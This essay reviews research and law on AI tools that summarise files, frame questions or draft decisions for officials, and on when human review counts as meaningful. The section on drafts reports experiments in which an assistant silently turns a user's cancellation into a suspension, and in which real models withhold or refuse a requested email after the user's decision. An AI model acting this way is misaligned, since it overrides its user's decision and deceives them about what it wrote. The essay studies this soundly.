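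In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) found that under the Shapley value, a party can receive more blame after improving its performance, even if everyone else's behavior doesn't change. The related Banzhaf index can assign too much blame. Their own method avoids both faults but assigns too little blame, so some of the failure goes unexplained.

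### Errors with and without the AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also criticise Shapley values, because a party that does more of the work may get more of the blame. They add that existing methods measure what parties actually caused, whereas they think a trustworthy AI system should be judged by what it ought to know. This second criticism is partly unfair, because Chockler and Halpern already let a court use the beliefs a doctor should have had, as do Friedenberg and Halpern.

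Their alternative is a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each variable depends on the others. One can change an equation and calculate what would have happened. The first step compares two ways of running the system:

**blameworthiness = γ × max(0, P(error with AI) − P(error without AI))**

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the score if the AI makes decisions cheaper. If AI summaries add six wrong refusals per 100 claims and γ is 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 0.06, or 0.048. Qi and colleagues do not set a value for γ, so a department could lower its score by claiming larger savings.

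The second step assigns responsibility for individual errors in a system where the AI decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. An error is avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on are responsible for avoidable errors. They are also responsible for inevitable errors when the AI decided alone. Asking a person would have made no difference in those cases, but Qi and colleagues think that a responsible system should have asked. If the AI did pass the case on, the person is responsible for the inevitable error. In practice, the AI's share of the responsibility would fall to the developer or the department.

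Qi and colleagues tried their framework on two tasks. In the first, the language model GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the official grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qi and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. Their definition requires a comparison with people working alone, but they do not report how well two human graders would have done. The 0.522 therefore includes any disagreement with the official grades that two human graders would also have produced.

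The second task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, does include a comparison. A weaker neural network decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger one, which stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.896 for the stronger network alone and 0.831 for the two together. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable, and the weaker network had passed on only two of the inevitable ones. The framework therefore holds the "doctor" responsible for two errors and the AI and its designer for the other 156.

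These figures are useful for finding faults in the rule for when to ask for help. They give little information about influence, because the study had no human doctor whom a machine could mislead.

### When the AI chose the facts

So far the formulas have mostly been applied to a machine that gives an answer. The missing doctor's letter is harder to handle with any of the three, because each starts from a list of facts and options that somebody has already drawn up.

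Chockler and Halpern's formula can handle the letter if the list includes it. If the officer would have allowed the claim after reading the letter, the omission scores 1. But an investigator who works from the summary has no reason to list the letter, and a cause that isn't listed gets no score.

The entropy formula fails even if the investigator knows about the omission, because it detects influence only when the machine's output varies. Suppose the tool leaves out doctors' letters in every case, and officers refuse half of the claims after thinking carefully about what remains. Because the omission is the same every time, knowing about it doesn't help to predict any particular outcome, and the human share is 100%. Similarly, if a tool always offered officers two options, "refuse" and "refer for interview", and they chose freely between them, the formula would give the software no share,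 although nobody ever had the option of allowing the claim. Douer and Meyer's full formula also includes the information that the machine acquired and analysed, but an omission that never varies would still make no difference to the result.

The model by Qi and colleagues comes closest, since it compares the whole process with and without the AI. If an officer reads the full file in the process without the AI, the comparison would include the extra errors caused by omissions. In their diagram, however, the reviewer receives the same original data as the AI. The comparison also requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and auditors can judge that only from the full files.

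### Deciding some cases without the AI

A department can avoid the problem of listing every fact by randomly choosing some cases and having officers decide them without the AI. It doesn't need to know in advance how the software might influence a decision, because any effect on results should appear as a difference between the two groups. What the department withholds depends on the tool:

- For a summary, officers in the comparison group read the full file.
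- For a draft, they decide and write their reasons before any text appears.
- For a model that selects claims for examination, the department also examines a random sample of claims, including some that the model passed over.

The Wisconsin trial shows that this is practical even when the law requires a human decider, because a judge decided every case in both groups. The software should still produce its output for cases where the decider doesn't see it, so that researchers can compare it with what people decide unaided. The people affected should not know which group they are in, because knowing could change their behaviour.

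Comparing only overall rates can also hide the software's effect. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of the cases without a visible recommendation and in 25.6% of the cases with one. But agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points when it was visible, so the software probably changed at least one decision in 18, with changes in each direction cancelling out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found tentative signs that the recommendations reduced unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and made the judge stricter with men whom the software rated as risky.

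*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Those aids give judges a score or a recommendation, so the conclusion may not hold for tools that choose what a decision-maker reads.

This kind of comparison would need about 770 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 26 in every 100. A large benefits agency could easily collect that many, but a small council might take years. A random sample of live cases would test the tool as caseworkers use it, whereas the Home Office's asylum pilot used only vetted summaries.

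Officers who have relied on summaries for years may also have become slower or less careful with full files. If so, the comparison group would make more mistakes than officers did before the tool arrived, which would make the tool look better than it is. Starting the comparison on the day the tool is introduced and keeping the early results would help.

None of this shows whether the summary changed a particular claimant's result. To test that, the department could give her full file to a second officer who has not seen the summary or the first decision. If the second officer allows the claim, that is some evidence that the summary mattered. But officers also disagree when no software is involved, so the department also has to measure how often two officers who both read the full file reach different results. A different result in her case means much less if that happens in 10% of claims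 than if it almost never happens.

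## What happens to a decision when AI selects the facts, frames the question or writes the draft?

Researchers have mainly used randomised comparisons to test what happens when AI selects the facts, frames the question or writes the draft. But most participants were volunteers who answered surveys, chose products or wrote short essays. Few studies have involved officials working on real cases, so the evidence is much stronger for effects on opinions than for effects on official decisions.

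### Choosing what people see

Research on selection began with search engines, which influence what people read first. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on search results whose order favoured one political candidate. According to *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), biased rankings can shift the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters. A ranking can have this effect even when the other results remain available further down the page.

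*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found a limit to the effect. Researchers showed American adults up to ten search results in either a heavily slanted or a more balanced order, and recorded their opinions before and after. They collected 200 responses for each of two sets of documents. The slant predicted how far opinions moved only when people clicked through to an article. This limit may not protect the benefit claimant, because an officer's job includes reading the pages and claims that a system selects.

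Search engines now often show an AI summary alongside the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The table gives the effect of seeing a summary, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

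| What people reported | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Both types of summary moved attitudes toward the view they presented. Intentions and policy support changed significantly only after a summary of harms, although the difference in persuasive power between the two types could be due to chance. A summary's placement had less effect than its presence on the page. Summaries at the top changed attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but had no detectable extra effect on intentions or policy support.

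A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation can matter when many cases are close to the line. Suppose officers' assessments of claims follow a bell curve and officers refuse the weakest 20%. If AI summaries made every claim look a quarter of a standard deviation weaker and officers kept the same standard, they would refuse about 28%. This assumes that officers respond to summaries as much as the survey participants did, which may not be true of trained staff applying fixed rules.

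Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. An experienced officer who knows the benefit rules well might therefore be less influenced. But even that officer knows nothing about a new claimant beyond what is in the file or its summary.

A summary can also unintentionally give a distorted selection of the evidence. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of customer reviews on Amazon give too much weight to fake reviews, because the software looks for themes that many reviews share and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. They tested this by studying products that are less likely to have fake reviews, such as those Amazon sells itself. Summarizing a benefit file could produce a similar problem. If six forms repeat a standard phrase about the claimant's mobility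 and only the doctor's letter describes her actual condition, a tool that looks for common themes might leave out the letter.

It is harder to establish whether a missing fact changes what the reader decides. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied AI assistants that omit critical information because of stored user preferences. One AI model played a non-expert who read the assistant's reply and made a plan, and another judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. In the comparison condition, 20% of plans were harmful, compared with 20% to 23% in the six other conditions, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant. The paper concluded that it had not established harm to decisions and that the effect on human readers was still an open question.

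A good explanation for this weak result is that the AI reader could fill many of the gaps from general knowledge and became less confident after very short answers. Neither would help the benefit claimant. An officer cannot work out from general knowledge that her doctor wrote a supportive letter, and a well-written page that leaves out one document gives the officer no obvious reason to doubt it.

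### When a summary changes the tone

A summary can include all the important facts and still leave a different impression from the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) labelled source texts and their AI summaries as positive, neutral or negative and compared the labels. Averaged over all the models they tested, the summary changed the tone in 26% of cases and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 10%.

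Most of these changes were mild. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reports results for four models that summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic products. The changes were usually between neutral and either positive or negative. Changes from positive to negative, or the other way round, occurred in at most 4% of any model's summaries.

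The researchers then tested whether readers act on such changes. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84% of those who read the summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews.

This gap of 32 percentage points is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone. If only complete reversals affected readers, and they made up 4% of summaries, the summaries would change only about one purchase in 100. Milder changes probably have some effect too, so the real figure could be higher. Most of the models were also small, and the only commercial one, GPT-3.5-turbo, was several generations old by December 2026. Even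 if the average effect is small, a few people may be badly affected, and a claimant whose file the software misrepresented is entitled to ask about her own case.

Correcting one distortion can make another worse. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies and found none that fixed every problem. For one model, making negative words less likely reduced changes of tone in product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text from 7% to 18%.

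Human summaries are not neutral either, but *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that AI news summaries often contained more framing than human ones, especially on science and public health. Framing means shaping how readers interpret events through selective emphasis and omission. The study compared summaries by 27 models with summaries written by people. Its benchmark contains 15,499 labelled examples, and the researchers checked the labelling against 320 examples that experts had labelled. The benchmark measures the text, so it does not show whether readers of the two kinds of summary would decide differently.

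### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI writing assistants can change the writer's views as well as the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Evaluations by 500 independent judges confirmed that the assistant's slant affected what people wrote, and a survey afterwards showed that it had also shifted their views.

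Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring the tests, and could accept each one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions as they wrote.

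People who wrote with the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. If this result carries over to officials, a tool that suggests reasons while they write could influence their decisions more than a memo with the same points.

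In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task to measure how far each person's views shifted. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the biased assistant shifted toward its position, while the control group's views did not shift.

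Suggestions of a whole paragraph may also influence writers' opinions more than shorter ones, according to the review of earlier experiments in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). A complete draft refusal is longer still, so it may have even more influence.

In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. Similarly, on a smaller scale, if every officer in a benefits department writes with the same tool, any bias in it pushes all their decisions in the same direction, whereas the officers' individual biases may partly cancel out.

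These experiments are limited because the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose, measured only the immediate effects, and studied people giving opinions on public issues. An officer has to apply rules to evidence, which should leave less room for a change of mind, although judgements about whether a claimant's account is credible may be more open to influence.

### Drafts that change a decision already made

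An officer may have already decided and use drafting software only to write the letter. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested a similar situation with 360 American adults. They managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. Later, the main investor pulled out most of the money. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

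Yang had scripted the assistant's replies, which differed between six groups. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the change.

| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation they had ordered | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
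| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its opinion | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted writing the letter | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension without mentioning it | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Fewer people sent a letter when the assistant objected openly than when it obeyed, but everyone who did sent the one they had asked for. When it changed the letter silently, about as many people sent a letter as when it obeyed, but three quarters of the group sent the wrong one.

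Some of these people may not have cared much about a fictional decision. Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 43% said afterwards that they preferred a suspension. But 11 of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The participants could not edit the letter directly, only approve it, ask for changes or hold it back. An officer who can rewrite a draft might catch more errors.

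Real language models sometimes make the same kind of change. In a separate test, Yang had six models help a company founder think through selling shares to the public. After ten turns, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to tell the board. Yang ran this conversation 15 times with each model. Only nine of the 90 responses carried out the decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later, and in 45 it refused or withheld the email.

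This was one scenario, designed to create a conflict between the earlier conversation and the final instruction, so the rates are weak evidence about routine office letters. But they suggest that software can affect a decision after a person has made it. If a draft changes a condition, a date or the outcome and the officer sends it without noticing, the claimant receives a decision that the officer did not make.

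### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Studies of doctors come closer to official decisions, because a reply to a patient can contain a professional judgement about what the patient should do. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer specialists to answer a total of 100 simulated messages from patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by the language model GPT-4 until they were acceptable to send.

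The doctors' unaided replies to patients averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the replies doctors edited from those drafts 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' unaided replies. GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to tell patients to come in for an examination and more likely to offer general education and advice on managing symptoms. Its drafts therefore included a judgment about how urgent each case was, even when they looked like help with wording.

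When doctors worked from a model's drafts, their agreement about the content of replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the drafts to express their own. More agreement is an improvement if the drafts are right, but a wrong draft could lead several doctors to the same mistake. In 7.1% of their survey responses, the doctors said that a draft posed a risk of severe harm if they did not edit it.

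This was a small study, with six doctors and invented patients, and results from working hospitals are mixed. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of messages. Physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. They wrote faster but lost the time they saved to extra reading.

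Clinicians at other hospitals relied less on the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies, with examples in which physicians kept the pleasantries but changed the substance. The original paper, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, includes a 103-word draft that the physician replaced with a 59-word reply.

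Doctors' corrections to AI-drafted notes probably depend on what they already know. Some clinics use AI to turn a recorded consultation into notes, which the doctor then checks. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examines the notes from 200 consultations. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40%) and symptoms (30%), and seldom changed the style (7%).

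These clinicians had attended the consultation, so they could compare the draft with what they had heard. A benefits officer who has read only a summary has nothing to compare it with. That doctors often correct AI notes is therefore weak evidence that officers would notice if a letter was missing from the summary.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

People who used the biased autocomplete tools usually did not recognise the tools' influence. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had affected their thinking or arguments. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people who had written with an AI assistant and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers felt fully in control because they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only among the ideas that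 the opinionated assistant offered.

A silent change can also feel like ordinary help. In Yang's experiment, seven of the 60 people who received the switched letter asked for a correction and sent the cancellation. The data do not show what the others understood when they sent the suspension. But on a seven-point scale, the group as a whole rated the assistant 2.6 for questioning their decision, almost the same as the 2.5 from people whose assistant had obeyed. Assistants that openly challenged the decision, or asked permission to comment on it, scored between 4.0 and 5.0. People seem to recognise influence more easily when an AI system states a view than when it builds the view into the text.

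The 11 caseworkers in the Home Office's asylum pilot denied that the summaries influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but participants in these experiments gave similar answers when the AI had influenced them.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people in advance that the suggestions were biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, since similar messages have helped people resist misinformation. They now think a warning may need to appear at the same time as the suggestion, but they have not tested this. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that knowing more about AI was only weakly linked to being less influenced by a biased model.

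A department therefore can't rely on a training slide telling officers that summaries may be incomplete. Telling the claimant that the department used AI serves a different purpose, because she knows that her doctor wrote a letter and can spot its absence from a summary more easily than the officer can.

### Courts and official decisions

The largest experiment with officials took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it. Another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and a third received only the general training. The judges mainly used JudgeGPT for legal research and writing help. The training in using JudgeGPT steered them toward limited tasks, such as improving text and summarising,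 and away from broad legal questions whose answers are harder to check.

Districts with more judges in the specially trained group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, the measured quality of written judgments rose slightly, and the researchers found little evidence that gender or religious bias in the judges' language changed.

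These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that JudgeGPT left case outcomes unchanged. The appeal rate is an imperfect measure of upstream influence, because someone who does not know that a summary left out a document may have no reason to appeal. The other measures cover speed and writing, not whether a judge would have decided a given case differently without the assistant.

AI preparation can also make official decisions more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and court lawyers on a tool for reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The tool checks a case against the legal requirements and gives recommendations, supported by quotes and tables from the original filings. For requirements that involve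 a long search through documents, reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time with the tool.

These are the best results for individual requirements, not averages. The tool also recommends an answer, so its effect combines the help it gives before the decision with the influence of its recommendation. But the quotes let a reviewer go straight to the primary record, unlike the Home Office's pilot summaries.

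*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 206 law students looked for passages in legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and judged the complaints' quality. Some students received a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages that the AI had highlighted, and others had both or neither. The summaries did not change the quality of the work or the time it took. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, and using both saved less time than highlighting alone.

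The students had the whole complaint in front of them and needed to search it, so a one-sentence summary could not replace it. The null result therefore applies better to an officer who uses a summary as a reminder than to one who reads it instead of the file. It also suggests that a benefits department could save time by having software mark important passages in the file. Officers might still skip the unmarked pages, so the department would need to check what the software fails to mark.

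### Compared with a human assistant

Few studies compare AI preparation with the human preparation it might replace, and those that do tend to assess the material instead of the resulting decisions. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave people information, some from generative AI and some from expert human sources, to help them decide about general topics and topics that require knowledge of chemistry. Participants found information labelled as AI-generated just as helpful as information labelled as human-written. But information can seem helpful and still be incomplete, as the doctor's letter shows.

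A judge writing in the legal journal Judicature asked law clerks and interns to summarise parts of a trial's testimony, and compared their work and speed with those of an AI tool called Merlin. The comparison can help a court choose between them, but it doesn't show how each affects rulings. To find that out, a court would need to give judges the same case with different summaries and see whether they reached the same result.

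Such a test should also measure how the errors are distributed. Two clerks are unlikely to overlook the same things, and a judge can ask either of them why a document is missing. If a department uses one AI tool, the same omission may occur in thousands of files. AI summaries could therefore be better than clerks' summaries on average and still consistently disadvantage one group of claimants, such as those whose best evidence is a single letter at the end of a long file.

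## When does a human reviewer make the decision a human one?

Under the oldest laws on automated decisions, whether a decision counts as human depends on how much judgement the reviewer contributed. These laws apply only when software decides with little or no human help, so a reviewer's involvement can exempt a decision from them. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea from that law through a European directive of 1995 to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

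### What "solely" means

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, have to meet further conditions.

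Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 would cover the automatic refusal of the disability claim. An EU department that refused claims this way would need a law permitting it. Because the file contains medical evidence, the department would also need either the claimant's explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

If "solely" meant that no human touched the case, an organisation could avoid the rule by having an officer click "approve" on every refusal the system produced. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token review.

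The duty to explain also depends on whether a decision is solely automated. An organisation that makes such decisions must disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that considers some of this information a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer.

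A claimant whose officer did consider the case can't rely on that duty. She can still ask for a copy of the personal data the department holds about her, which should include an AI summary of her file, but she may not think to ask.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, 85.96%, and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

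The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Software produced the score, so the second condition was met. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself a decision about the woman.

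The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision. The bank would owe one but could not give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This ruling matters for upstream contributions because it means a decision can occur before a person signs it. If an outside firm scored disability claims and officers refused nearly everyone with a high risk score, the firm's scoring could count as the decision, even though the officers signed the letters. The firm could not defend itself by citing the officers' freedom to disagree, since they hardly ever did.

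The ruling is hard to apply because, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion and an input when another bank weighs it against other evidence. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how lenders will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores.

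The standard is also hard to meet. A score that changed six in every 100 claims from approval to refusal would harm hundreds of people in a large benefits system, but it would be far from determining the result in almost all cases.

### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, on 5 February 2026. The amended UK GDPR, still formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement does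 or does not count as meaningful.

Most automated decisions are now lawful in Britain if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, let them contest the result and give them access to human intervention. The general ban still applies to significant automated decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for some decisions that a law or contract makes necessary in the public interest. A disability claim contains a lot of health data, which is sensitive, so the difference between a real review and a token one matters more for this claimant than for someone refused a phone contract.

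The ICO gives the most detailed account of a real review. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
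- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Review also has to happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because the designers finished their work long before anyone made a claim. Typing in the data doesn't count either. Organisations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

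According to the guidance, some outcomes that a computer settles by itself are still human decisions. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, a person made that decision. The one-line rule that rejects every benefit form received after a deadline would probably be treated the same way, even though no official sees the late forms.

These criteria are provisional. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

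The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that organisations overrate their own human reviews.

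### Two cases about Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, which included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also deactivated accounts temporarily if ratings fell too low, and permanently if they stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

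The Dutch authority found that no human had reviewed Uber's automated decisions, so it did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It says that its policies include human review, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has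 appealed, and no court had given a final ruling as of October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

An earlier Dutch case is more useful for finding the boundary because it involved a claimed human review. Four drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023. Uber said its software had only flagged the cases. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two members of Uber's risk team then made each decision, following internal protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings.

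The court looked for evidence that this process, which was careful on paper, had affected the decisions. For three of the drivers, Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber did not show the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court held that these three decisions were solely automated. The fourth driver had been interviewed before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened in that case.

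An interview lets the person affected add facts that the software missed, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind. A phone call to the disability claimant could have brought her doctor's letter back into the case. The Amsterdam ruling also sensibly puts the burden of proof on Uber, because Uber knew what its reviewers had done and the drivers did not. Uber lost when it could not show what the reviewers had done.

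The Dutch authority proposed a similar standard in a 2025 consultation. Reviewers would need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and would have to use it when a case warrants it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

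### California's two triggers

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the main duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover businesses but not government departments. A business that uses the technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare must give notice beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

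The technology counts only if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involvement, a reviewer must meet all three parts of a test:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
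3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second part is the most demanding. If a lender's employee reads an applicant's credit score but ignores their payslips, the employee has analysed the output but not the other relevant information. The lender would still be using automated decision-making technology, even if the employee understood the score and could have overruled it.

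An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor. The regulator dropped this provision, so the rules do not cover a recommendation that an informed reviewer considers and accepts, however persuasive it is. The rules also exclude spell-checkers, calculators and spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making, so the exclusion depends on a tool's effect, as it should in a robust definition.

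Senate Bill 947, a California measure of September 2026 on employers' use of automated systems, instead applies when an employer relies "primarily" on a system. This compares the system's weight with that of everything else the employer considered. An employer could read the whole personnel file, meet the three-part test and still rely primarily on the system's score, so the bill covers some decisions that a person really made. Primary reliance is also hard to prove, because it is difficult to measure each factor's share in a decision. A system that supplied one of five equal reasons for a dismissal would not be the primary basis for it, although the dismissal might not have happened without it.

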